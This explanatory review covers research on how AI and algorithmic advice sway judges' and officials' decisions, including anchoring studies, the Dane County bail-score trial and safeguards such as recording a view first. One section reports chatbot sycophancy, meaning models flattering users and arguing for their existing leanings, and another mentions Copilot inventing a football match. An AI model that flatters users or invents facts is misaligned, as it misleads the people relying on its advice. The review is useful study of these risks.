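Englich also describes more realistic versions, in which a journalist's question or a spectator's shout affected the sentences. The journalist asked judges whether a rapist's sentence would be higher or lower than one year, or higher or lower than three. The spectator shouted either "Give him five years in jail!" or "Set him free!"

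Anchoring can have a large effect on sentencing. In *Anchoring effect*, Mussweiler, Englich and Strack report an experiment in which a computer science student supplied the prosecutor's demand. Judges who considered a demand of 34 months gave sentences almost 8 months longer than judges who considered one of 12 months, about a third of the difference between the demands. Englich reports that experienced judges were influenced as strongly as junior lawyers but felt more certain of their decisions.

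### The size of the effect across studies

*Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making* (Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues, 2021) combined 29 studies with 8,549 participants. On average, the judgements of people who saw an anchor differed from those of people who saw none by 0.58 standard deviations. If sentences for the same crime have a standard deviation of four months, that is a shift of about 2.3 months. The average difference between people who saw a high anchor and people who saw a low one was 0.91 standard deviations, or about 3.6 months. This difference is larger partly because the low anchor lowers judgements while the high one raises them.

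Both figures may be too high, since Bystranowski and colleagues found signs that studies with weak results were less likely to be published. Most of the studies also used mock jurors, and most presented the case as a short written description, where a number stands out more than it would in a week of testimony. The review found preliminary evidence that legal expertise and the number's relevance affect the strength of anchoring, which leaves some doubt about Englich's finding that experience made no difference.

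Anchoring also occurs outside law. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis covering many subjects, found a difference of 0.825 standard deviations between high and low anchors, and the effect remained large after a correction for unpublished studies. But numbers that people just happened to see had a weaker effect or none. FORRT's *Subliminal anchoring*, an entry in a public record of replications, lists two large attempts that failed to produce anchoring with numbers shown too briefly to notice. A judge is therefore more likely to be swayed by a proposed sentence she considers than by a number she happens to see, such as a page number.

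Experiments in which AI shifts people's judgement don't establish how often it changes real decisions. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found that judges in real courts often override risk scores. Englich cites court files in which sentences closely tracked prosecutors' demands, but prosecutors usually demand longer sentences for worse crimes, so the severity of the crime may explain the match. The experiments avoid this problem by keeping the crime the same.

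### Why a number has this pull

One explanation is that people treat a proposal as information. If a trained prosecutor asks for nine months, a judge can reasonably infer that similar cases have led to sentences of about nine months. The dice experiments were designed to rule out this inference, so something else must contribute.

Another explanation is that considering a suggested sentence brings to mind evidence that supports it. A judge deciding whether nine months is too high first considers reasons why it might be right, such as the eleven earlier thefts, and those reasons are still fresh when she chooses her own sentence. *Playing dice with criminal sentences* (Englich, Mussweiler and Strack, 2006) reports a fourth experiment in which incriminating arguments came to mind more readily after a high demand than after a low one.

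According to a rival theory, the anchor changes only how people turn an opinion into a number. A juror may think an injury was "serious" whatever the plaintiff demands, but $200,000 sounds like a serious amount after a demand for $300,000 and an enormous one after a demand for $20,000. In some studies of damages, a higher demand raised the award without changing how badly jurors thought the plaintiff had suffered, which fits this theory. Bystranowski and colleagues judge that the evidence favours neither theory and that each may explain some cases.

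The difference affects how to read a judge's reasons for a decision. If the anchor changes which facts come to mind, her reasons will tend to favour the AI proposal, and she will sincerely believe them. If it changes only her choice of number, her reasons will be the same as they would have been without the anchor.

### Measuring how far someone moves

Researchers measure the influence of a recommendation by its weight of advice:

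weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a judge first favours a sentence of 24 months, an AI system recommends 36, and she settles on 30. She has moved 6 of the 12 months towards the advice, so the weight is 6 ÷ 12 = 0.5. The weight would be 0 if she had stayed at 24 and 1 if she had adopted 36. It would be negative if she had settled on 22, because she would have moved away from the advice.

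The measure requires a first estimate, so it doesn't work for a judge who read the recommendation before forming a view. It is also undefined when the advice matches the first estimate, because the formula then divides by zero, even though the match may have made the judge more confident. When the advice and the first estimate are close, a small change in the judge's estimate can produce a large weight. For example, a judge who starts at 24, hears 25 and decides on 26 has a weight of 2.

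A high weight is a mistake only if the advice deserved less. Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, use a standard model in which people combine estimates according to how precise they believe each to be. If the official's errors and the system's errors are unrelated and neither tends to be too high or too low, the best weight on the advice is

(official's typical error)² ÷ [(official's typical error)² + (system's typical error)²].

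A hypothetical official's forecasts of the court backlog typically miss by 10,000 cases. The table shows how much she should trust each of three systems, and what happens if she always moves halfway to the system's forecast. Errors are in thousands of cases.

| System's typical error | Best weight | Her error at the best weight | Her error if she moves halfway |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.8 | 4.5 | 5.6 |
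| 10 | 0.5 | 7.1 | 7.1 |
| 20 | 0.2 | 8.9 | 11.2 |

An official who moves halfway toward the AI's forecast does worse than if she had copied it when the system is the most accurate one, and worse than if she had ignored it when the system is the least accurate. The same weight of 0.5 can therefore be too cautious or too trusting, so the weight alone does not show that anyone over-trusts AI. In Liu and Sinchaisri's model, the weight depends on how accurate the official believes the system is, and she can overestimate or underestimate its accuracy.

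A roll of the dice should get a weight of 0, so the experiments on lawyers are clear evidence of error. It is harder to tell whether a judge who moves from 24 months to 30 has made an error, because a sentence has no true value that anyone can check later. Her move may be justified if the AI analysis pointed out an earlier conviction that she had missed, but she has less reason to move if it contained only the number 36.

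### The City Manager Game

Officials increasingly have more than one AI adviser, for example a system their department bought and a chatbot on their own phone. Liu and Sinchaisri studied this with an online game in which 69 participants on a university course acted as city managers. In each round, players read about a municipal problem, such as how many people would apply for a grant, and made a forecast. They then usually saw advice before making a final forecast. The researchers had written all the advice beforehand, but labelled it as coming from the city's "enterprise AI", a "personal AI" or a human expert.

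When players saw advice from both AI sources, a weighted average best described their final forecasts, with a weight of 0.35 on their own first view, 0.37 on the enterprise AI and 0.28 on the personal AI.

The game is poor evidence that people trust machines either more or less than experts. In rounds with a single adviser, the weight of advice was 0.65 for the enterprise AI and 0.55 for both the personal AI and the human expert, but the ranges of uncertainty overlap widely. The ranking also depends on the method. These figures give more influence to rounds in which the advice was far from the player's first forecast. When the researchers instead calculated the weight in each round and averaged it by player, the human expert came first with 0.44, followed by the personal AI with 0.41 and the enterprise AI with 0.38.

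The advice generally helped. In the first block of rounds, the average error fell from 69.4 in the initial forecasts to 45.6 in the final ones, and later blocks showed similar improvements. Some of the improvement may have come from people reconsidering their forecasts, since the researchers had no group that revised its forecasts without advice.

Players often went without the personal AI's advice when it took effort to get. When they had to type a four-character code within ten seconds, they obtained the advice in 50.7 per cent of rounds. This fell to 29.7 per cent with a ten-character code, and to 19.6 per cent when they had only eight seconds to type it. Twenty of the 69 players never obtained the advice in these rounds, while three always did. Two officials with the same software may therefore receive very different amounts of AI advice.

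An adviser who knows about the chatbot can try to correct for it. Suppose that a department and its minister both expect a backlog of 80,000, and her chatbot predicts 95,000. If she gives all three figures equal weight, the department can bring her back to 80,000 by telling her 65,000. But if she never asks the chatbot, she averages only two figures and ends up at 72,500. If the department thinks there is an even chance that she will ask, Liu and Sinchaisri's formula gives about 75,400 as the figure to report. She then arrives at about 77,700 without the chatbot or 83,500 with it, because no single figure from the department can bring her to 80,000 in both cases.

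The researchers tested a simpler version of this tactic by setting the enterprise AI's advice as far from the true answer as the personal AI's, but on the opposite side. The average error was 24.9, compared with 30.3 for unadjusted advice, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers also knew the true answers, which a department would not. A department that tried this would put a forecast it did not believe into the file, misleading both the minister and any auditor who read it later.

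### Why detailed stories feel likely

A written scenario can shift someone's judgement even if it contains no numbers. In a story about a port town, for example, the ferry stops, the fish plant cuts its shifts, young families leave, the school closes and the doctor moves away. Each event seems to explain the next, so the ending may feel almost inevitable.

Suppose each of the five steps has an 80 per cent chance of happening. If the steps are independent, the chance that all five happen is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent. The story is therefore about twice as likely to fail at some step as to come true in full, even though each step is likely.

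The steps in a good story are seldom independent. For example, families are more likely to move away after the local plant cuts its shifts. The probability of the whole story is therefore the chance of the first step multiplied by the chance of each later step, given the ones before it. If the first step has a chance of 0.8 and each of four later steps has a chance of 0.95, the whole story has a chance of about 0.65. Even when the steps are closely linked, the story cannot be more likely than its least likely step, and adding a detail either lowers its probability or leaves it unchanged.

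People often judge two things together to be more likely than one of them alone, a mistake called the conjunction fallacy. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Tversky and Kahneman described Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice. They asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. About 85 per cent of respondents chose the second answer, which can't be more likely because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

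The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and other critics replied that people may not understand "likely" in the mathematical sense, and that far fewer make the mistake when asked how many out of 100 women like Linda fit each description. The objection has less force against another experiment in the same article, in which professional forecasters gave numerical probabilities. One group put the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983 at 0.14 per cent on average. Another group put the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would then break off relations at 0.47 per cent, although the first estimate should cover a break for any reason, including an invasion.

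The invasion gave the forecasters a reason for the break that they might not have thought of. A good scenario does the same for a minister, but she is mistaken if she judges how likely an event is by how easily she can picture it. An LLM can give a plausible cause for almost any outcome in seconds, so she will see many more such scenarios than human writers could have given her.

### Conversations that draw decisions together

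Chatbots also tend to flatter their users and agree with them, which is known as sycophancy. Two officials who lean slightly in opposite directions on whether to close the ferry might each finish a conversation with a chatbot determined to get the outcome they already leaned towards. Conlon and Schwardmann tested this in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026).

The researchers recruited 1,500 people and used 30 tasks, including investing money, predicting the stock market, supporting a public policy and sharing money with a stranger. Each participant did ten tasks. They read each task, said which way they were leaning, and then made their decision without a chat, after a chat with an ordinary AI model, or after a chat with a model the researchers had instructed to be more sycophantic.

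The ordinary model gave 63 per cent more arguments for a user's initial leaning than against it. Even so, the chats reduced the average gap between people who had started with opposite leanings by 0.22 standard deviations, which would be about 5.5 points on a 100-point scale if decisions had a standard deviation of 25. The gap narrowed by a statistically significant amount in ten of the 30 tasks and grew significantly in only one.

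Chats with the AI drew people together, although 82.3 per cent of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed had predicted that the chats would push people apart. The most likely explanation is that even a flattering adviser mentions points that the user had overlooked. In tasks with a correct answer, the ordinary model improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations. The more sycophantic model drew people together less, and the result could not be distinguished from having no chat.

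The chats also made people more confident that they had decided well. In tasks with a correct answer, some of that confidence was justified, since accuracy rose too. In tasks that depended on personal values, confidence rose by about the same amount, but nobody could say whether the decisions had improved. Judges often work on questions of this kind. Unlike the participants, they also hear from opposing lawyers.

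Whether convergence is good depends on why it happens. If a chatbot reminds two judges of the same relevant precedent and they give similar sentences for similar crimes as a result, they are treating defendants more equally. If the chatbot gave both of them the same wrong precedent, their agreement would make the mistake harder to spot.

### When several systems share one error

Suppose an official thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the backlog will pass 80,000. She asks two AI systems, and both estimate 90 per cent. If she weights all three figures equally, as the players in the City Manager Game roughly did, her new estimate is (60 + 90 + 90) ÷ 3 = 80 per cent.

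That may be sensible if the systems reached 90 separately. But if both relied on the same mistaken newspaper report, she has only one independent opinion besides her own. Counting it once would give (60 + 90) ÷ 2 = 75. If she kept counting each system separately, a third that relied on the same report would raise her estimate to 82.5 and a fourth to 84, without adding any information.

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, measured how similar different models' errors are. He asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 resolved Metaculus questions. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77, where 1 would mean the errors rose and fell together perfectly. By the standard formula, averaging three forecasters with that correlation reduces random error only as much as averaging about 1.2 independent ones, though Spiro gives the figure as 1.3.

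The error correlation of 0.77 probably overstates how many mistakes the models share. If two forecasters correctly give each coin toss a 50 per cent chance of heads, both will be off by 50 points in the same direction every time, so their errors will have a correlation of 1 although neither has made a mistake. Some of the 0.77 comes from this sort of shared bad luck. Spiro contrasts it with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, but he took those from earlier research on different questions. On average, each of the three models overestimated the chance of "yes" by between 7 and 14 percentage points, which is better evidence of a common fault. The models are old, so the exact figures may not apply to current ones.

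Spiro then looked for signs that the models' errors had spread to people. He took 179 Metaculus questions that were open when OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, and compared the site's combined human forecast before November with the first one after 1 February 2023. The human forecasts had moved towards the AI forecasts, but also towards what eventually happened. After allowing for that, he found no clear sign of AI influence (p = 0.36). For every 10 points between the AI forecast and the earlier human one, the human forecast moved an extra 0.23 points towards the AI's, with a plausible range from −0.27 to 0.73.

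The range makes a large early effect unlikely on that site, but the study could easily have missed a small one. A study of this size would detect a true effect as small as the one he measured only about 23 per cent of the time. The test also covers a short period after the launch, and the AI forecasts came from later models that nobody could have consulted then. Metaculus combines forecasts by taking their median, which barely moves if a few people copy a chatbot.

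Another of Spiro's comparisons suggests that the models may have learned their errors from people. Before ChatGPT, the human forecasters' estimates were too high on roughly the same subjects as the models' estimates, especially technology. The comparison covers only five subject areas, so it is weak evidence. If the models did learn their errors from people, an official whose own view matches the AI forecast has less reason for confidence than she might think, because both may come from the same news coverage.

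The forecasters in the study were also more accurate than the models, with a Brier score of 0.084 against 0.161 for the best model (lower is better), so they had good reason to ignore a chatbot. Spiro recommends repeating the test on less expert groups, who may be more willing to treat an AI answer as authoritative.

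## What happened when judges and officials received AI advice

In the dice experiments, a meaningless number changed the sentences that lawyers chose for a written case. Working judges have proved harder to influence. In the best trial so far, risk scores changed a small share of bail decisions and did not measurably improve them. The evidence on officials comes mostly from experiments. In one well-documented government case, the agencies neglected good forecasts.

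### How the Dane County trial worked

In 2017 Dane County, Wisconsin, which includes Madison, began giving the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) to the officials who decide on bail. The county calls them commissioners, but most studies of the trial call them judges. They see people who are still in jail shortly after an arrest and choose mainly between a signature bond, where the person signs a promise to return to court and pays nothing, and cash bail, where the person has to deposit money before leaving jail.

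The judge received a printout with the defendant's PSA scores, the criminal record and age used to calculate them, and a recommendation that the judge was free to ignore. A separate set of local rules produced the recommendation by combining the scores with county policy, state law and available resources.

Researchers from Harvard's Access to Justice Lab randomly assigned which cases came with a printout for the judge. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) explain in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* that a clerk numbered the cases in order of arrival. Staff calculated a score for every case but gave the judge the printout only if the case number was even. Prosecutors could not steer a case into either group because only the clerk knew which numbers were coming up.

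In both groups the judge also had a police officer's sworn account of the incident. The defence lawyer sometimes described the person's job, family and time in the area, and the prosecutor sometimes added details about the arrest. The score was therefore one of several pieces of information, unlike the prosecutor's demand in a one-page experiment.

The lawyers also saw the printout, according to *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024), a summary of the trial's final report. Some of the score's influence may therefore have come through their arguments. PBS Wisconsin describes a hearing in the county at which the prosecution asked for $300 in cash bail and the defence asked for a signature bond. The defendant had three pending cases and had missed a court date. The commissioner called it "a close call" and then said,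 "I'll order a signature bond and go along with the Public Safety Assessment."

The trial assigned cases from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. Its best-known analyses use 1,891 cases from the first 12 months and count only each person's first arrest.

### How often the judges agreed with the score

Staff calculated the recommendation even when the judge did not see it, so researchers could measure how often the two would have agreed anyway. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, give these figures:

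| Recommendation | Judge's decision | Judge did not see the score | Judge saw the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | Signature bond | 510 (54.1%) | 543 (57.3%) |
| Signature bond | Cash bail | 89 (9.4%) | 70 (7.4%) |
| Cash bail | Signature bond | 195 (20.7%) | 162 (17.1%) |
| Cash bail | Cash bail | 149 (15.8%) | 173 (18.2%) |

Judges who saw the score agreed with it in 75.5 per cent of cases, while judges who had not seen it made the same decision as the score in 69.9 per cent. Seeing the score therefore raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points, with a margin of error of about four points either way. This removed roughly a fifth of the disagreements, which would otherwise have occurred in about 30 of every 100 cases.

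Dyevre and Shahvaroughi write that judges who received the score followed it 70 per cent of the time. Judges who had not seen the score made decisions that agreed with it just as often.

The judges rejected harsh recommendations much more often than lenient ones. They ordered a signature bond in 48 per cent of cases where they saw a recommendation for cash bail, but demanded cash in only 11 per cent of cases where they saw a recommendation for a signature bond.

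Each group received 705 signature bonds, so the score mainly changed who had to pay. In the full trial, the shift was clearest among people with high scores. Of those who scored 5 out of 6 for the risk of a new crime, 58 per cent got a signature bond when the judge did not see the score, compared with 45 per cent when the judge did. Bail of $500 or less accounted for most of the difference.

Judges also became more consistent. In *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System*, the interim report to the county, Greiner, Halen and colleagues (2020) found that the type and amount of bail varied less when judges had the printout. They described this effect as strong and the shift towards the recommendations as mild.

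### Measuring errors when half the outcomes are missing

Ben-Michael and colleagues distinguish two kinds of error. A judge can give a signature bond to someone who then misses court or commits a crime, or demand cash from someone who would have behaved well without it. Researchers can count the first kind but not the second, because nobody sees what a person who had to pay would have done on a signature bond. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem.

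Random assignment gives a way round it. The preliminary counts that Imai and colleagues published for new crimes show how:

| | Judge did not see the score | Judge saw the score |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, new crime | 211 (22.4%) | 202 (21.3%) |
| Signature bond, no new crime | 494 (52.4%) | 503 (53.1%) |
| Cash bail | 238 (25.2%) | 243 (25.6%) |
| Total | 943 | 948 |

Random assignment should give both groups about the same share of people who would stay out of trouble on a signature bond. Nobody knows that share, but it cancels out when the groups are compared. If the judges with the score gave signature bonds to 0.7 percentage points more of these people, they must have demanded cash from 0.7 points fewer. Mistaken signature bonds also fell by 1.1 points, so the two kinds of error together fell by slightly less than two points.

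A difference that small could easily be due to chance. The margin of error for these raw counts is about seven points either way, so the true effect could be a useful improvement or some harm. Ben-Michael and colleagues used slightly updated data and adjusted for details such as age and criminal record, which can narrow the margin. They found no significant change in errors for missed hearings, new crimes or new violent crimes, and they describe their estimates as relatively precise.

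The calculation assumes that the score affected people's behaviour only through the judge's decision. But in the hearing that PBS Wisconsin describes, the commissioner told the defendant the recommendation based on his score. Hearing that a formula rated him a good risk might change how a defendant behaves, which would make the assumption false, though nobody has shown that this happened.

Imai and colleagues also found suggestive evidence that the score made judges more lenient towards women at every level of risk and stricter towards men with high scores. They found little effect on racial differences, and the final report found no significant change in its measures of racial fairness.

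### The score on its own

No court based bail decisions on the score alone, but researchers can estimate what would have happened if one had. Judges who had not seen the score gave signature bonds to 195 people for whom it recommended cash bail. Suppose 130 of them stayed out of trouble. Following the score would have meant demanding cash from all 130 unnecessarily. It would also have meant giving signature bonds to the 89 people for whom the score recommended them but from whom the judges demanded cash. Even if all 89 would have behaved well, following the score would have led to at least 130 − 89 = 41 more unnecessary cash demands than the judges made.

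Ben-Michael and colleagues calculated limits of this kind from the real outcomes. They found that following the score alone would have led to unnecessary cash bail much more often than the judges' decisions did, while the difference in mistaken signature bonds was generally not significant. The pattern was particularly strong for non-white people.

The researchers then asked how bad an unnecessary demand for cash must be, compared with a mistaken signature bond, for the judges to be clearly better than the score. It had to be 1.63 times as bad when the concern was missed hearings, and 0.35 times as bad when it was violent crime. Many people would say that a violent crime is more than three times as bad as an unnecessary bail demand, and for them the trial does not settle whether the judges or the score did better. But the score was not clearly better at any ratio the researchers tried, from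 0.01 to 100.

The researchers also gave the facts behind the PSA to Llama 3, an LLM from Meta, and asked it to choose between release and cash bail. It too was harsher than the judges. Llama 3 is an old model and had no police account to read, so the result is weak evidence of how a current model would do with the whole file.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a 2018 study in which another algorithm did much better in a simulation. Kleinberg and colleagues trained a machine-learning system on past bail cases and estimated that it could have cut crime by up to 24.7 per cent without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9 per cent without more crime. The judges in the study released people with a 75 per cent risk almost as often as people with a 48 per cent risk, and gave too much weight to the current charge. The Dane County result is therefore evidence about one simple score and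 the judges who used it, and does not show that judges predict better than any algorithm could.

### Why the score did not reduce crime

The final report also compared what happened to people in the two groups, because a score could improve bail decisions without preventing any crimes. When judges had the score, 28 per cent of cases involved a new crime before the case ended, compared with 27 per cent when they did not. Violent crime, missed hearings and days in jail also did not differ significantly between the groups.

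Griffin and colleagues offer two explanations and call both uncertain. One is that the score did not separate high-risk people from low-risk people well. Among people who spent at least a day out of jail, those with high scores for missing court missed it only slightly more often than those with low scores. The other is that bail made little difference. The researchers estimate that the bail decision would change whether a person offends for only about 5 per cent of people.

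If the second explanation is right, any tool would have a limited effect, however accurate it was. Among people who scored 5 for new crime, showing the score moved 13 in every 100 from a signature bond to cash bail. If having to pay deterred 5 per cent of those 13 from crime, the score would have prevented 0.65 crimes per 100 people, too few for the trial to detect. A court that wants fewer missed hearings may therefore gain more from a measure that changes behaviour, such as a text reminder, than from a better forecast.

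### Which overrides helped

In 2003 Virginia introduced a risk tool at sentencing to identify low-risk offenders whom judges could keep out of prison. Stevenson and Doleac studied the results in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2024). Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that judges often departed from the tool's advice and that its influence fell over time. If judges had come to trust the tool more, its influence should have risen.

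Judges were more likely to give a more lenient sentence than the tool advised when the offender was young, married or employed. The link with age may arise because youth raises most risk scores, while many judges treat it as a reason for mercy. Those judges may have predicted the risk correctly and still preferred a shorter sentence. Race was also associated with overrides, but towards longer sentences for Black offenders. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi take this as a sign that bias may have caused some overrides.

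Stevenson and Doleac estimated that if judges had always followed the tool, sentences would have been shorter and fewer people would have been in prison, with slightly more reoffending. This is roughly what the legislature wanted. But they had to assume that people in prison would have reoffended as often as released people with the same score. If judges imprisoned people for good reasons that the score left out, following the tool would have led to more reoffending than they estimated.

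*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, examines which judges improve on an algorithm when they override it. The courts they studied assigned bail cases to judges more or less at random, so lenient and strict judges received similar defendants. The lenient judges' cases therefore give some evidence of how the people detained by strict judges might have behaved if released. In the 2023 version of the study, about 90 per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and about 10 per cent did better.

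The researchers then searched the case reports for details the algorithm had not used. The successful judges were less likely to release people whose cases involved aggravating circumstances or violence against an adult. The unsuccessful ones were more likely to jail people with an address in another state, which did not predict misconduct particularly well. These explanations are tentative because the study covered only 62 judges. Still, the results suggest that a court should check what reasons its judges give for overrides and how those cases turn out.

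### How a trial can change the response it measures

The Dane County analysis assumes that a judge's response to one printout does not depend on the others. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, argue that this is unlikely. A judge who sees the score in only half her cases may ignore it to treat everyone alike. She may also learn what the score usually recommends and apply the same reasoning when there is no printout. Either habit would make her decisions with and without printouts more similar and hide some of the score's influence.

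In their simplest model, the judge's chance of following the score depends on how often she has seen one. Suppose the score recommends cash bail in 30 of every 100 cases in which she would give a signature bond, and her chance of following it is 0.1 plus 0.4 times the share of earlier cases that came with a score. If a trial shows the score in half the cases, that chance is 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.3, so the score changes 9 decisions per 100. If the court then shows the score in every case, the chance rises to 0.5 and the score changes 15 decisions per 100. The trial would have underestimated the effect by 6 decisions per 100.

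A trial can also overestimate how much a score changes decisions. Judges may respond less as they see more "high risk" warnings, perhaps because they cannot detain or supervise everyone. Suppose a judge's chance of following the score is 0.5 minus 0.4 times the share of earlier cases in which she saw a warning, and the score flags half of all defendants. If the trial shows her scores in half of her cases, she sees a warning in a quarter of them, so her chance is 0.4 and the score changes 12 decisions per 100. Once every case has a score, she sees a warning in half of them, so her chance drops to 0.3 and the score changes only 9. The threshold for recommending cash bail therefore affects how often she follows the score, because it determines how many warnings she sees.

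In a third model, judges trust a tool less after seeing it make mistakes. Mistakes are difficult to discover in bail cases because many outcomes are never visible.

Raji and Liu simulated these habits with the Dane County data. Changing how they spread the scores among judges altered the estimated effect by up to ten times for non-white women, but hardly at all for white men. The simulations show how large the distortion could be if judges behave as the models assume. Imai and colleagues had tested whether one case affected the next and found no significant effect. Raji and Liu reply that the test only reshuffled the order of the cases, so it could not detect whether judges responded to the overall share of cases that came with a score.

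One solution is to give some judges the score in every case and others in none. This requires many judges, because with only a few, a difference between the groups might only reflect which judges were in them. Dane County could not have done this if, as Raji and Liu say, the data they used covered only one judge.

In *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, Clark-Bernhardt (2019), a county manager, announced that from 3 January 2020 Dane County staff would print the score for all eligible defendants in custody. The county thus adopted a policy that the trial had not tested, four years before the final report.

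### Officials who follow advice selectively

Fewer field studies have examined officials, but some experiments resemble their work. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, ran three such experiments in the Netherlands. In the first, 605 people received a prediction that other evidence called into question. Some were told it came from an algorithm and others were told it came from a human expert. Those who were told it came from an algorithm were no more likely to follow it, and the two later experiments had the same result.

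The second experiment, with 904 people, also varied whether the advice fitted a stereotype about a social group. People were more likely to follow advice that fitted the stereotype, whether it came from an algorithm or an expert, which the researchers call selective adherence. Someone who does this may override AI advice often and still let it reinforce a prejudice, because they check only the advice that surprises them. West Midlands Police made a similar mistake when they accepted the football match that Copilot had invented.

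The third experiment tested 1,345 civil servants and found no selective adherence. It took place soon after a scandal in which the Dutch tax authorities had wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud with the help of a discriminatory algorithm. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination, in which case the result may not last. Alternatively, civil servants may be less prone to the error than the public.

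In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) studied national security decisions with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft and could change their answers after receiving advice from a human or an AI system. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to rely on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew the most. An introductory course could therefore make officials trust AI more without making them better at spotting its errors. But the participants were members of the public, so trained analysts may respond differently.

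### When agencies ignored good forecasts

American intelligence agencies had the opposite problem with forecasts from crowds of people. From 2011 their research arm, IARPA, funded a large forecasting tournament. A team led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers did best by selecting good forecasters and combining their estimates. From 2010 to 2020 the agencies also ran an internal prediction market, where staff with security clearance could forecast world events, but it did not become a regular part of the agencies' analysis.

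Poor accuracy does not seem to explain this. Stastny and Lehner (2018) found the market more accurate than the agencies' written reports on the same questions, though readers first had to turn the reports' wording into probabilities. Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2023), in *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis*, trace the failure to obstacles inside the agencies. A crowd's forecast also gives a minister or president a number without the explanation a written briefing contains.

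These forecasts came from people, so the case is only indirect evidence about AI. An LLM can supply the explanation that the market lacked, which may make officials more willing to use its forecasts. But a persuasive explanation does not make a forecast more accurate, and it could lead officials to accept an inaccurate one.

### Whether judges rely on AI too much

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the available evidence does not suggest that judges rely too heavily on AI advice. Frequent overrides and the tool's fading influence in Virginia support this, as does the small shift in Dane County. Laboratory studies of bail predictions also support it. In one, people changed their prediction in only 7 per cent of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice.

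A review of 22 observational studies suggests a larger influence, with the odds of being locked up 37 per cent lower where courts used risk tools. If half of defendants would otherwise be locked up, that would reduce the share to about 39 per cent. But more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias, for example because a court may introduce a risk tool alongside other reforms. The Dane County trial therefore deserves more weight.

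The trial is good evidence that judges do not follow a score automatically, but weaker evidence that they avoid automation bias. A judge could reject half of a tool's recommendations and still accept some that she should have doubted given the police account. Ben-Michael and colleagues found no clear sign that the judges were good at choosing which recommendations to override. To measure automation bias directly, researchers would have to know which recommendations were wrong on the evidence available at the time.

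The review is also limited to risk scores for bail, sentencing and parole, mostly in the United States, and leaves out document generation and legal research. It draws mainly on work in English from 2010 to 2025 and is not based on an exhaustive search for relevant studies.

LLMs probably influence judges differently from bail scores such as the PSA. A PSA printout gives a few numbers and the facts behind them, and the judge still has to form her own view of the case. An LLM's draft ruling selects the facts, supplies the reasons and proposes the result, so she may have no view of her own to compare it with. Accepting a draft also saves hours of work, while accepting a bail score saves almost none. But unlike a score, a draft contains reasons and citations that she can check.

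A court could test whether LLM drafts change who wins by adapting the Dane County method and giving judges a draft only in even-numbered cases. Researchers would find it harder to tell whether the drafts improved the rulings, because most disputes have no later outcome, such as a missed court date, against which to check them.

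## Protecting independent judgement

Most safeguards against being swayed by an AI answer give the judge or official something to compare it with, such as her own earlier view, an opposing argument, past cases, the original documents or a colleague's decision. They all take time, and most of the evidence for them comes from people who are not judges.

### Writing down a provisional view

Before opening the AI output, the judge reads the file and writes down the result she favours, her main reasons and how sure she is. If she later changes her mind, she notes what changed it. An official does the same with a number, writing down an estimate before seeing the AI's figure, such as a backlog of 76,000 cases.

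A judge or official who records her own decision before seeing the AI's answer can't use that answer as her starting point, and an auditor can later work out how much weight she gave it. Researchers use the same order for that reason, for example in *More Isn't Always Better* (2026). The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, suggests in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) asking staff for their own decision first when a task is not urgent.

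Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this order and two similar designs on 199 people. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75 per cent of the time. Some participants worked alone, and others saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation straight away. To make them think first, the rest had to either decide before seeing the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to see it.

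When the AI was wrong, people working alone picked the right ingredient 49 per cent of the time. People who saw the suggestion and explanation straight away did so 8 per cent of the time, and those who had to think first did so 27 per cent of the time. Thinking first therefore recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to the AI's mistakes. The three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that writing down a decision works better than a short wait.

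Thinking first made almost no difference over all the questions (57 per cent correct against 56). A quarter of the AI's suggestions were wrong, so people who thought first probably did slightly worse when the AI was right, at roughly 67 per cent against 72. A court with a very accurate tool might gain nothing overall from this safeguard, but might still want it where the tool's mistakes would do the most harm.

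The designs that made participants think also seemed more complex to them. The more people liked or trusted the design they used, the worse they tended to do when the AI was wrong. A court that chooses a tool by asking staff which one they prefer may therefore choose the one that protects them least from the AI's mistakes.

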